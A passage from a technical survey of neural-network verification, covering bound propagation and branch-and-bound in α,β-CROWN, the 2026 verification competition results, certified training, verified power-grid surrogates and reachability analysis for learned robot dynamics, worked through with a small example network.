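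Every run of the network satisfies these constraints, so the maximum of the program is at least the maximum of N. By weak duality, every feasible point of the dual program gives an upper bound on both. The slope α is a dual variable. It splits the weight of 5 on h₃ between the two lower limits, putting 5α on h₃ ≥ −z − 0.5 and 5(1 − α) on h₃ ≥ 0.

For a deep network, the dual program has the form of a network that uses the same weights and runs from the output back to the input, so computing a bound takes one backward pass. Wong and Kolter set the slope of every unstable neuron to u/(u − l), which avoids optimization. For the third neuron of N, this slope is 0.25, and the bound is 2.875.

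### The limit of one neuron at a time

The linear program for N reaches its maximum of 2.5 at z = −0.5, with h₁ = 0.25, h₂ = 0.75 and h₃ = 0. By strong duality, 2.5 is also the tightest bound that any choice of slope can give.

At z = −0.5, the actual network has h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.5. The linear program allows h₁ = 0.25 even though the first neuron's input is negative, because the upper line for the whole interval equals 0.25 at that point. It also allows the first two neurons to have positive outputs at the same time, which never happens in the actual network.

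Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that the existing methods based on linear programming all fit one framework, which relaxes each neuron separately. They then used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bound that the framework allows for networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. Even this bound did not close much of the gap between the fast methods and the failures that PGD could find. Further progress therefore requires more information about how the neurons behave together, not just better slopes.

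One source of such information is a constraint that covers several neurons at once. For the second and third neurons of N,

3·relu(−z) − 5·relu(−z − 0.5) ≤ 1.25 − 0.5z.

Both sides are linear between consecutive points −1, −0.5, 0 and 1, so checking these four points is enough. At these points, the left side equals 0.5, 1.5, 0 and 0, and the right side equals 1.75, 1.5, 1.25 and 0.75. Adding the first neuron's line, 0.5z + 0.5, gives N(z) ≤ 1.75.

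Optimization researchers call such an added constraint a cutting plane, because it cuts off impossible points that the relaxation allows. α,β-CROWN can include cutting planes in its bound propagation. Choosing them is the hard part, because 10,000 unstable neurons form about 50 million pairs.

### Splitting the domain

A smaller domain also gives tighter lines. Suppose the verifier cuts the interval at z = 0. On the right half, from 0 to 1, the first neuron is always on and the other two are always off, so N(z) = z, which is at most 1. On the left half, from −1 to 0, the first neuron is always off and the second is always on. Only the third is still unstable, and

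N(z) ≤ −3z + 5α(z + 0.5) = (5α − 3)z + 2.5α.

With α = 0.6, the coefficient of z is zero and the bound is 1.5, which is exact. The slope still matters after the split, since the bound on the left half would be 3 with α = 0 and 2.5 with α = 1.

Branch-and-bound repeats this step automatically. The verifier keeps a list of pieces it has not yet proved safe. It computes a bound for each piece, removes the pieces whose bound is good enough, and cuts the others in two. It also searches each piece for a counterexample. When the list is empty, the property holds everywhere. If time runs out first, the answer is "unknown".

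In the first section, one search and one duality bound did not determine whether two proposed buffers for N were safe. Branch-and-bound shows that a buffer of 2 is safe, because the bound is at most 1.5 on each half of the interval. A buffer of 1.2 is unsafe, because gradient ascent within the left half reaches z = −0.5 from almost any starting point.

Which input the verifier cuts affects its speed. α,β-CROWN usually cuts the input with the largest product of coefficient size and range width, since that input contributes most to the bound. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of pieces at once, but the number of pieces doubles with every input the verifier cuts, and a small color photograph has 3,072 inputs.

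For images, verifiers therefore usually split on the state of a neuron. In N, they might treat separately the case where the third neuron is off and the case where it is on. When it is off, z + 0.5 is at least 0, and the lines for the other two neurons give N(z) ≤ 2 − z. The verifier uses the condition by adding a nonnegative multiple β of z + 0.5, which can only raise the right-hand side:

N(z) ≤ 2 − z + β(z + 0.5).

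With β = 1 this is 2.5. When the third neuron is on, it contributes exactly 5z + 2.5, so N(z) ≤ 4z + 4.5. Since −z − 0.5 is now nonnegative, we can add 4(−z − 0.5) to this bound, which gives 2.5 again. The multiplier β is another dual variable, and is the β in α,β-CROWN.

This split has achieved nothing so far, because the lines for the first two neurons still assume that z can be anywhere from −1 to 1. Recomputing them makes the difference. When the third neuron is off, z lies between −0.5 and 1, and the new lines give

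N(z) ≤ (2z + 1)/3 + 3·(1 − z)/3 = (4 − z)/3,

which is 1.5 at z = −0.5. When it is on, z lies between −1 and −0.5, every neuron is stable, and N(z) = 2z + 2.5, which is also at most 1.5. The recomputation costs time for every piece, so a verifier has to weigh fewer pieces against faster ones.

### Encoding the network exactly

A mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, can describe a ReLU without any relaxation. With a switch s that is 0 or 1, the constraints for a neuron with input t and output h are

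h ≥ 0, h ≥ t, h ≤ u·s, h ≤ t − l(1 − s).

If s is 1, the second and fourth constraints force h = t. If s is 0, the first and third force h = 0. General-purpose solvers can then find the exact maximum, again by branch-and-bound. They begin by letting each switch take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating s from the constraints gives h ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l), the upper line from before, so the solver's first upper bound for N is also 2.5.

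N has three switches, which make eight combinations, but only three of these occur as z varies. Running time can grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons, so α,β-CROWN uses this encoding only for smaller networks.

*E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) searches for failures using an exact encoding without switches. The encoding writes the input of a ReLU as t = p − q and its output as h = p, with p and q nonnegative and p·q = 0. Either p or q must then be zero, so h equals relu(t). Every solution corresponds to a real run of the network, so any violation a local solver finds is a true counterexample. On digits and small photographs, this search found markedly more damaging disturbances than PGD did, and its running time grew polynomially while the mixed-integer solver's grew exponentially.

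E-Globe combines the search with β-CROWN's bounds. It chooses the next neuron to split partly by which neurons are on at the worst input found so far. It can stop when the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the worst case is at most a chosen ε, so the user learns its value to within ε even if the property is neither proved nor refuted.

### What verifiers could decide in 2026

The annual verification competition is the best comparison of these methods, because the organizers run all the tools themselves on machines of equal cost. In 2026, 13 tools competed on 24 main benchmarks with 3,373 problems. Each problem asked whether a property holds for every input in a given set. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. The organizers then rescaled the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool received 100 points.

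α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points, ahead of Vibecheck with 2,279, PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. All four use GPUs, and Ladner and colleagues conclude that linear bound propagation inside branch-and-bound remains the best approach. Vibecheck's developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and it received no penalties.

The winner decided 3,164 problems, or 94 percent, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The simple entry that runs PGD and then computes bounds without splitting found 1,007 counterexamples but proved only 544 properties. Search alone was thus nearly as good at finding counterexamples, but most of the proofs required more than one round of bounds. The comparison somewhat overstates the value of splitting, because the simple entry ran without a GPU and returned no answers on several benchmarks.

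These are the winner's results on eight of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Size of network | Problems | Proved safe | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 parameters | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Filtering sentences sent to chatbots | 4,000 parameters | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Photographs, VGG-16 | 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
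| Photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million parameters | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs, networks trained for provability | not listed | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Photographs, small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, weights of only +1 and −1 in most layers | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

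Verification on ACAS Xu has become much faster. Early runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools each solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, and the winner usually needed a few seconds.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The winner solved every problem for the largest network in the table, VGG-16, an image classifier with 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. But in some of these problems only one pixel can change, while in others all of them can. Changing one input value moves the image along a line, so the problem has one dimension, like N, and most neurons may stay in the same state throughout.

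The winner solved 15 of the 18 problems in under 30 seconds each and needed about 18 minutes for each of the other three. Ladner and colleagues don't report how many pixels were changed in each problem or how large the changes were. The result shows that bound propagation can run on a network of this size, but without those details it is weak evidence that VGG-16 resists realistic disturbances.

The transformers, by contrast, have only two or three layers, and each color value may change by just 1 on a scale from 0 to 255, yet the winner left 77 of the 200 problems undecided. Transformers multiply activations by one another and use the softmax function, and both operations have looser linear bounds than a ReLU. The benchmark's designers also removed every image that a basic version of CROWN could certify, as they did for the benchmarks with 100 and 200 classes. The winner's results on these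 three benchmarks therefore understate the share of ordinary images it could certify.

### Wrong answers and rounding

One tool, ACT, reported that all 200 transformer problems were safe, taking about one second on each. There are reasons to doubt this result, though ACT may have found a much better method. ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks, and its result resembles the unsound one that Marabou returned on a transformer benchmark in 2023. The benchmark's designers had excluded nearly all images with known adversarial examples, so a false claim of safety would probably go unnoticed. If the organizers discarded ACT's answers, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck would both gain points and keep their places.

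Across the main benchmarks the tools received these penalties, for wrong answers or for missing counterexamples:

| Tool | Penalties |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| The simple entry | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

Agate's penalties came largely from a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT received 86 of its 94 penalties on the sentence benchmark. Without those 86, its 963 correct answers there would have earned 89 points, enough for NeuralSAT to overtake PyRAT for third place.

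A low penalty count does not prove that a tool is sound, because a false claim of safety usually loses points only if another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, uses an optimizer to push the worst of them closer to a violation, and reports a property as safe if it finds no violation. Its developer describes this method as unsound, but the tool made 204 such claims and received only two penalties in total. Almost all of these claims concerned networks with two to five inputs, where a thorough search has a good chance of finding any failure.

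Rounding causes a subtler problem. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it came within a small tolerance of violating the property. For example, the statement that N(z) is at most 1.50005 is true, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, z = −0.5 would count as a counterexample because N is 1.5 there. One tool could prove the statement and another refute it, and both would be correct under the rules.

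In 2026 the organizers required a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the allowed set, and they ran the network on it with a fixed version of the software. If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample counted in full. If the output only came within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool still received its points, but the organizers did not penalize tools that had claimed safety. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because the fixed software also rounds.

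Proofs have the same weakness, because rounding in a verifier's arithmetic can push a computed bound slightly below the true maximum. PyRAT's developers state that their tool remains sound under rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Without this protection, a bound that barely meets the limit is not strictly a proof.

### Training networks to be provable

N is hard to bound because its neurons offset each other, with the third lowering the output where the second raises it steeply. The single neuron 1.5·relu(−z) has the same maximum, 1.5, and interval arithmetic computes it exactly. But this neuron approximates N poorly, giving 0.75 instead of 1.5 at z = −0.5 and 0 instead of 1 at z = 1.

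Certified training makes the same trade on a large scale by minimizing a sound upper bound on the worst-case loss. The trained network tends to have fewer unstable neurons and less cancellation, so the verifier's bounds are tighter, but it also has less freedom to fit the data. Wong and Kolter used their dual network to train a digit classifier this way, with a proven error below 5.8 percent when each pixel may change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

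Later methods often train with plain intervals, which are loose but cost only about as much as two ordinary passes through the network. Training on the interval bound alone restricts the network severely. Recent methods therefore minimize a weighted average of the interval loss and the loss on adversarial examples. One such method, MTL-IBP, produced the networks trained for provability in the competition. The benchmark's author, Konstantin Kaulen, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

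| Dataset and largest change per color value | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Proven accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 of 255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 of 255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 of 255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 of 255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 of 255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
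| TinyImageNet, 1 of 255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Mądry and colleagues trained a network against PGD on CIFAR-10, with the same changes of up to 8. It classified 87.3 percent of unaltered images correctly, but PGD cannot guarantee any minimum accuracy under attack. The standard network in the table is guaranteed at least 35.5 percent accuracy against any adversary limited to those changes, but it classifies only 57.2 percent of unaltered images correctly. Not all of the 30-point difference in accuracy on unaltered images comes from the training method, because the two networks also differ in architecture and age.

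Even within one method, a more accurate network can have lower proven accuracy. Of the two networks for changes of up to 2, the wide one is more accurate on unaltered images, but its proven accuracy is almost 6 points lower. It may still be the more robust of the two, because the verifier ran out of time on some images. If all of those images were safe, the wide network's accuracy against a perfect adversary would be 74.6 percent, compared with 72.6 percent for the standard network. Across all six networks, the verifier reached its time limit on 2,994 of the 60,000 images, and these runs alone took about 35 days of computing.

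## Power-grid models inside an optimizer

The verifiers in the last section check an already trained network. A grid operator must also decide how much power each generator should produce. The standard form of this problem, alternating-current optimal power flow (AC-OPF), is to find the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand while keeping voltages and line flows within their limits. Demand changes, so a robust version requires the limits to hold for every load in a range. In the notation of the first section, x lists the generator settings, z lists the loads, and f(x, z) is the largest amount by which the grid exceeds a limit.

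### Products and sines

This problem is nonconvex even without a neural network. The power that enters the grid at a bus, a point where lines, generators or loads connect, is voltage times current. Currents depend linearly on voltages, so power is a sum of products of voltages. If each voltage is written as a magnitude and an angle instead, the formulas contain sines and cosines of angle differences.

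Suppose a lossless line joins two buses with fixed voltage magnitudes and carries 10·sin θ units of power, where θ is the angle between the two voltages. A load of 5 units needs sin θ = 0.5, which holds at 30 and 150 degrees but not at their midpoint, 90 degrees, where the line carries 10 units. A convex set contains the midpoint of any two of its points, so the angles that serve this load do not form a convex set.

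A lower limit on voltage magnitude is also a nonconvex constraint. The voltages (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), written as real and imaginary parts, both have magnitude 1, but their midpoint, (0.6, 0), has magnitude 0.6 and violates a lower limit of 0.9.

### Why engineers train surrogates

Operators must solve AC optimal power flow (AC-OPF) repeatedly as wind, solar output and demand change. A neural surrogate is trained on solved examples to map loads to a solution. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, trained two kinds for test grids of 57 to 793 buses. The first predicts generator settings and leaves the rest to a conventional power-flow solver, which is 40 to 140 times faster than solving the full problem. The second predicts the voltage at every bus, from which simple formulas give all the flows, and is 6,780 to 60,397 times faster.

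Both kinds came close to the conventional solver's cost, with scores of at least 95.8 percent. But a surrogate can be accurate on average and still break a limit at some load. If s(z) is the surrogate's answer for load z, the requirement is

f(s(z), z) ≤ 0 for all z in Z.

After training, s is fixed, so only the inner maximization over loads remains.

### The worst violation of a trained surrogate

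*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) computed such worst cases for DC-OPF, a simpler, linear approximation that holds every voltage magnitude constant and makes line flows linear in the angles. A mixed-integer program can describe both this approximation and a ReLU network, because the network is piecewise linear. On grids of up to 300 buses, the worst violations over all allowed loads were up to ten times as large as the worst in the data. They occurred at the edges of the training range, and they shrank when the training loads covered a wider range than the test loads.

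To reduce the number of binary variables, Venzke and colleagues fixed every neuron that was always on or always off across the training and test samples. This weakens the guarantees, because a load outside those samples might switch one of these neurons, and the program would then no longer match the trained network.

With the AC equations, the products of voltages turn the mixed-integer program into a quadratic one that is often intractable, according to Giraud and colleagues. Bound propagation can enclose products and sines between linear bounds. The annual verification competition tests this with ml4acopf, a benchmark proposed by researchers at Georgia Tech and Los Alamos National Laboratory. Each network in the benchmark combines a ReLU network that predicts an AC-OPF solution from the loads with a part that computes how far that solution violates a constraint. The researchers built the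 physics into the network because the competition's file format could not express sines and cosines.

The benchmark has nine networks with 4,000 to 680,000 parameters and 22 to 402 inputs. Its 69 problems cover power balance at each bus, line flows, generator limits and voltage limits. Each problem starts from a load profile with a known feasible solution, lets the loads vary around it, and asks whether the violation can exceed a threshold. Ladner and colleagues report these results for 2026:

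| Tool | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 60 | 6 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 45 | 3 | 21 |
| PyRAT | 34 | 6 | 29 |
| NNV | 16 | 3 | 50 |
| Simple entry (PGD, then bounds) | 17 | 0 | 52 |

The designers had chosen the load ranges and thresholds so that a simple gradient search found no counterexample. The competition's simple entry also found none, but at least six existed. The 62 proofs cover only loads near particular profiles, and they rule out only violations above a tolerance.

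Giraud and colleagues attempted a broader guarantee. They let every load vary independently between 60 and 100 percent of its nominal value and looked for the size of the worst violation. The verifier α,β-CROWN only checks whether a proposed bound holds, so they ran it repeatedly in a binary search. If it proved that the violation was at most 4, for example, they would try 2, and if that check ended in a counterexample or a timeout, they would try 3. The smallest proved value is a sound upper bound on the worst violation.

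They also trained a second version of each surrogate with an extra penalty on the upper bound from bound propagation. For the surrogates that predict voltages, the worst violations of generators' active power limits were as follows, in "per unit", the standard relative unit of grid engineering:

| Buses | Ordinary training: worst test load | Ordinary training: proved bound | Trained with bounds: worst test load | Trained with bounds: proved bound |
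|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.10 | 68.89 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 118 | 1.21 | 70.98 | 1.48 | 2.32 |
| 300 | 3.80 | 171.85 | 3.70 | 17.20 |
| 793 | 0.75 | 3,820 | 0.76 | 4.66 |

The true worst case lies between the test value and the bound. Training with bounds reduced the proved bound by a factor of 10 to 820, but the worst violation among the 5,000 test loads rose on three of the four grids and fell only slightly on the 300-bus grid. Much of the reduction therefore probably comes from the networks being easier to bound rather than safer. Giraud and colleagues attribute the largest bounds to loose relaxations and short time limits.

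Some of the guarantees are already useful. On the 57-bus grid, the bound on line overloads fell from 10.96 to zero, so no load in the range overloads a line in the predicted state. On the 793-bus grid, the bound on voltage violations was still 0.35, which Giraud and colleagues acknowledge may be too large for wide use. Generator violations matter less, because an operator can cap a generator's output at its limit.

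The predicted state may also fail to serve the requested loads. On the 793-bus grid, training with bounds lowered the average match between predicted and requested load at individual buses from 89.5 to 84.9 percent for active power and from 81.7 to 72.0 percent for reactive power. A proof that the predicted voltages are safe then applies to somewhat different loads from the ones the operator requested. *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model* (2026) describes a search for a related failure, in which a network predicts that a quantity is within its limit but the true power-flow equations give a violation.

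### Embedding a network with binary variables

An operator who wants to optimize the settings x, rather than only check a fixed surrogate, can use the cutting-set loop from the photonic case, with loads as the listed disturbances. As in that case, x is guaranteed to be safe only if the adversary's problem is solved exactly, and guaranteed to be the cheapest safe choice only if the master problem is solved exactly too.

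If a trained network predicts the violation from x and z, a solver can handle both problems with the mixed-integer encoding of ReLUs. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) explains that only neurons that can switch within the allowed inputs need a binary variable. The adversary needs one copy of the network, and the master needs one for every listed load. *Enhanced Optimal Power Flow Using a Trained Neural Network Surrogate* (2026) embeds a network in a distribution-grid problem, using one binary variable per hidden neuron and time step. It states that modern solvers handle hundreds of these variables efficiently, but a network with 50 hidden neurons over 24 hourly steps already needs 1,200.

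Solving time also depends on the range assumed for each neuron's input. The distribution-grid model assumes −1,000 to 1,000 for every neuron, so the solver's first relaxation lets a neuron with input 0 produce any output up to 500. The third neuron of the small network N has a true range of −1.5 to 0.5, and with that range the relaxation allows an output of at most 0.375 for the same input. But if the assumed range is too narrow, the program excludes valid solutions.

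Sreekumar, Vitercik and colleagues (2026), in *DCEmbed*, tested how far exact encodings scale. One problem had 150 decision variables and used the same network in 30 constraints. When the network had three layers of 64 neurons, or 5,760 neurons across all copies, neither of two exact encodings improved on the starting solution within the time limit. In a water-treatment problem with 800 copies of a network, about 89,000 binary variables remained after the solver tightened the ranges, and the exact encodings made almost no progress.

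The number of binary variables is only a rough guide to difficulty, though. A third problem used 4,913 copies of a one-layer network, and Gurobi, using its own encoding, found the best solution in a median of 96 seconds. The problem had only 16 yes-or-no decisions, so there were at most 65,536 candidates.

DCEmbed itself avoids binary variables by writing the network as one convex function minus another. For N, these are

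g(z) = relu(z) + 3·relu(−z) and h(z) = 5·relu(−z − 0.5).

At each step, the method replaces h by its tangent at the current point. The resulting approximation of N is convex, so ordinary software can minimize it, and it is never below N. For example, the tangent to h at z = −0.9 is −5z − 2.5, and g minus this tangent is smallest at z = −1, where N is 0.5. The next step stays there, although the true minimum is 0, at z = 0. DCEmbed found good solutions much faster than the exact encodings in most of the tests, but Sreekumar and colleagues give no guarantee of optimality. In the cutting-set loop, a heuristic like this could replace the master and risk only a higher cost, but it could not replace the adversary, because it might miss a load for which the settings are unsafe.

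### Solving the equations with a global solver

A global solver can work on the power-flow equations directly, which removes the surrogate's prediction error. *GEAR* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds one from the bound propagation used in α,β-CROWN. The solver uses branch-and-bound to minimize an objective over a box of variables, subject to nonlinear constraints, and computes a lower bound on the objective in each piece of the box.

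A verifier's bound ignores constraints on the variables, which can make it useless here. Suppose x and y lie between 0 and 1, their product must be at least 0.5, and the goal is to minimize x + y. The minimum is √2 ≈ 1.41, at x = y ≈ 0.71. Without the product constraint, the lower bound over the whole box is 0. Every smaller box that contains the corner (0, 0) has the same bound, so splitting alone never raises the overall bound.

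GEAR brings the constraint into the bound. Since y is at most 1, the product xy is at most x, so every feasible point satisfies 0.5 − x ≤ 0. For any multiplier λ ≥ 0, adding λ(0.5 − x) to the objective can only lower it at feasible points. The minimum over the box of

x + y + λ(0.5 − x)

is therefore a valid lower bound on the constrained problem. The expression is linear, so the solver picks the better end of each variable's range and needs no optimization software. With λ = 0.5 the bound is 0.25, and with λ = 1 it is 0.5. GEAR improves the multipliers by gradient steps, and as with the slopes in α,β-CROWN, stopping early loosens the bound without making it wrong.

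The linear constraints also shrink the box. Here, 0.5 − x ≤ 0 excludes every x below 0.5. On the smaller box, xy is at most y, which gives a bound of 1 and excludes every y below 0.5. With both variables between 0.5 and 1, xy is at most 0.5x + y − 0.5, and the bound rises to 1.25. If some nonnegative combination of the linear constraints is positive everywhere on a box, the box has no feasible point and the solver discards it.

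The product has two such upper planes on each box. A conventional solver can keep both in a linear program, which would give a bound of 1 on the original box instead of 0.5. GEAR's basic bound is looser because it uses one plane at a time, but a graphics processor can compute it for thousands of boxes at once.

Zhou and colleagues compared GEAR with six other global solvers on 505 problems, with a limit of 180 seconds each. They counted a problem as solved if the solver's feasible solution and proved bound were within 0.01 percent of each other.

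| Solver | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GEAR | 421 |
| Gurobi | 401 |
| SCIP | 364 |
| BARON | 297 |

GEAR solved 38 problems that Gurobi did not, and Gurobi solved 18 that GEAR did not. All six of the other solvers failed on 16 problems, each of which contains exponentials, logarithms or trigonometric functions. On problems that both could solve, GEAR was far slower, with median times of 4 to 29 seconds, compared with less than 0.1 seconds for the fastest competitor. GEAR solved 293 of its 421 problems without any splitting. It ran on a GPU, while the other solvers ran on a CPU with 16 threads.

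GEAR does not handle integer variables, so it cannot be used to choose which power plants to switch on. It also does not handle variables without finite limits, and it solved no problem with more than 1,000 variables. The voltages of a 793-bus grid alone need 1,586 variables, and in the cutting-set loop a 300-bus grid would reach 1,200 when the second load is added to the list.

When a global adversary for the grid equations searches over loads, it also chooses the voltages that go with them. In the two-bus example, a load of 5 units has solutions at 30 and 150 degrees. A real grid operates at the smaller angle, but the solver may pick the larger one and report a violation that would never occur. The result is then safe but too cautious. The modeler can avoid this by adding a limit on the angle.

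### Networks with a convex shape

A modeler can also restrict the surrogate so that the optimization problem becomes easy. An input-convex neural network uses ReLUs, and its weights are nonnegative in every layer after the first. Weights on direct links from the inputs to later layers may have any sign. The output is convex in the inputs because a sum of convex functions with nonnegative weights is convex, and so is a ReLU applied to a convex function.

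Such a network needs no binary variables when a constraint sets an upper limit on its output. A linear program can replace each neuron h = relu(t) with the inequalities h ≥ 0 and h ≥ t. The program may then overestimate the output, but an overestimate never makes an upper limit easier to satisfy, so the constraint stays exact. This fails for a lower limit. If the network predicts a voltage that must be at least 0.9, the program can set its estimate to 0.9 even when the network predicts less.

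Convexity in the decision x makes the master problem easy, but the disturbance z needs the opposite shape. Let x be the reserve capacity, let two loads deviate by z₁ and z₂ from their forecasts, each between −1 and 1, and let an input-convex network predict the overload

f(x, z) = relu(z₁ + 2z₂ − x) + relu(z₁ − z₂).

The operator wants the smallest x that keeps f at or below 2. A convex function on a box is largest at a corner, so four evaluations settle each x:

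| z₁ | z₂ | Overload at x = 0.5 | Overload at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The answer is x = 1, but gradient ascent can miss this. With x = 0.5, a search that starts at (0.5, −0.5) climbs to (1, −1), where the overload is 2, and misses the overload of 2.5 at (1, 1).

Using one copy of the network for each of the four corners gives an exact linear program for x. With n loads there are 2ⁿ corners, so the 57-bus grid, which has 42 loads, has about 4.4 trillion even if only their active power varies.

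Duality would avoid the corners, but it needs f to be concave in z. A modeler can build a network with both properties, for example

f(x, z) = g(x) + x·Az − h(z),

where g and h are input-convex networks and A is a matrix of weights. For a fixed x, the inner maximization is a linear program in z, and the three-step recipe from the first section turns the whole constraint into a convex one. The restriction is severe, however. A line can overload in either direction, so its overload may be high at both ends of a load range and low in the middle, and no concave function of the load has that shape. The modeler can work around this case by using a separate network for each direction.

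Liu, Kronqvist and Oliveira (2026), in *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation*, add an upper limit on the output for cases where the inequalities alone are not exact. The limit is the lowest concave function that stays above the network on the box, and they compute it from the network's values at the corners. In the example with x = 1, this limit is 1 at the forecast (0, 0), where the true overload is 0. The inequalities and the upper limit together give the tightest possible convex relaxation, and no comparably easy construction exists for general ReLU networks. Their branch-and-bound algorithm then splits the ranges of the inputs instead of the states of the neurons. If the inequalities are already exact, it finishes without splitting.

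In case studies on food aid, oil-well routing and wine blending, the input-convex networks matched ordinary ones in accuracy, and the resulting problems were faster to solve and scaled better. The new algorithm did best where the number of corners stayed manageable. These results depend on the data being close to convex or concave. To check this, Liu and colleagues suggest training three small networks: an ordinary one, an input-convex one, and an input-convex one on the negated data. If neither input-convex network comes close to the ordinary one in accuracy, the data are not close enough to convex or concave. AC power flow involves products and sines, so there is no general reason to expect its data to meet this condition.

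### Uncertainty sets drawn by a network

So far the set Z has been a box, and for a power grid a box is probably too large. Giraud and colleagues trained on loads with a correlation of 0.75, because neighboring demands tend to rise and fall together, but their proofs cover every combination of loads in the box. The worst case may therefore be a combination that rarely occurs.

Goerigk and Kurtz (2020), in *Data-Driven Robust Optimization using Unsupervised Deep Learning*, let a network define the uncertainty set instead. They train a network φ to map past observations close to a fixed center point m, and then use the set

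U = { c : ‖φ(c) − m‖ ≤ R }.

The radius R controls how cautious the decision is. If φ(c) = relu(c) + relu(−c) = |c|, with m = 2 and R = 0.5, then U consists of two separate intervals, [−2.5, −1.5] and [1.5, 2.5]. In general, U is a union of convex pieces, one for each on-off pattern of the neurons that occurs in U.

When a constraint is linear in c, the gaps between the pieces don't matter, because filling them in leaves the maximum unchanged. Using duality still requires a short description of the filled-in set, and none is available when the set has many dimensions. Goerigk and Kurtz prove that maximizing a linear function over such sets is strongly NP-hard.

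The cutting-set loop solves the problem. The adversary is a mixed-integer program that encodes φ with binary variables and adds the norm limit as a convex quadratic constraint. If the solver finishes, it returns the true worst case in U, so the final decision is safe for all of U. On random data and realistic traffic data, the resulting decisions often had lower costs and violated fewer constraints than those from a kernel-based clustering method and the convex hull of past observations. The safety guarantee covers only U, whose boundary the network learned from past data, so a new kind of demand can still fall outside it.

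## Robots that plan with learned dynamics

Unlike a power-flow model, which gives the state of the whole grid in one calculation, a robot's model usually predicts only the next fraction of a second. A planner that looks ten steps ahead therefore applies the model ten times, each time to its own last prediction. To guarantee that a plan is safe, the planner needs a bound at every step on the reachable set, which contains all the states the robot could be in given the allowed errors. The simplest way is to bound the first step, use the result as the input range for the second, and so on. Each step makes the bound looser, so it can grow quickly even if the true reachable set stays the same size.

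### Boxes that grow at every step

A rotation shows the problem without any neural network. Suppose a state has two coordinates that both start between −1 and 1, and every step turns the state by 45 degrees around the origin. The true set of possible states is a square that turns in place. A method that stores only a range for each coordinate replaces the turned square with the smallest upright box around it, which is √2 times as wide. The next step turns this larger box, and the method encloses it in a still larger one. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide as the original square.

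For a turn by an angle θ, each step multiplies the width by |cos θ| + |sin θ|, so many small turns do more damage than a few large ones:

| Turn per step | Steps in a full turn | Width of the box after a full turn, relative to the true set |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 4 | 1 |
| 45° | 8 | 16 |
| 10° | 36 | about 200 |
| 1° | 360 | about 480 |

The box grows because it discards the connection between the two coordinates. If they start as a and b, each between −1 and 1, a 45-degree turn makes them (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2, each between −√2 and √2. To get the new first coordinate, a second turn subtracts the second of these from the first and divides by √2, which gives exactly −b, still between −1 and 1. A method that kept only the two ranges has to allow anything from −2 to 2.

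Keeping a and b in the formulas avoids the loss. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) do this in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* by treating many steps as one large network and bounding it in a single pass. This gives tighter bounds than working one step at a time but takes more computation. The bounds also loosen as the networks grow, and Nath, Yin and Chou put the practical limit for this kind of analysis at a few hundred neurons.

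With nonlinear dynamics, every step also adds a relaxation error, which later steps can amplify. If each step adds 0.01 and the dynamics multiply any deviation by 1.1 per step, the total after 50 steps is 11.6, but if they multiply it by 0.9, the total never exceeds 0.1. Good feedback control, which pulls a robot back toward its path, therefore also tightens the bounds.

### Taylor models joined to linear bounds

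In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, Shen and Chou (2026) built DiffReach, a tool that computes reachable sets fast enough for a robot to use while it moves. It represents each set with a Taylor model, which is a polynomial in the starting values plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error.

For example, let the current state be x = 1 + 0.1z, with z between −1 and 1, and let the next state be x² − 2x. Interval arithmetic puts x² between 0.81 and 1.21 and 2x between 1.8 and 2.2, so the difference lies between −1.39 and −0.59. The Taylor model keeps z:

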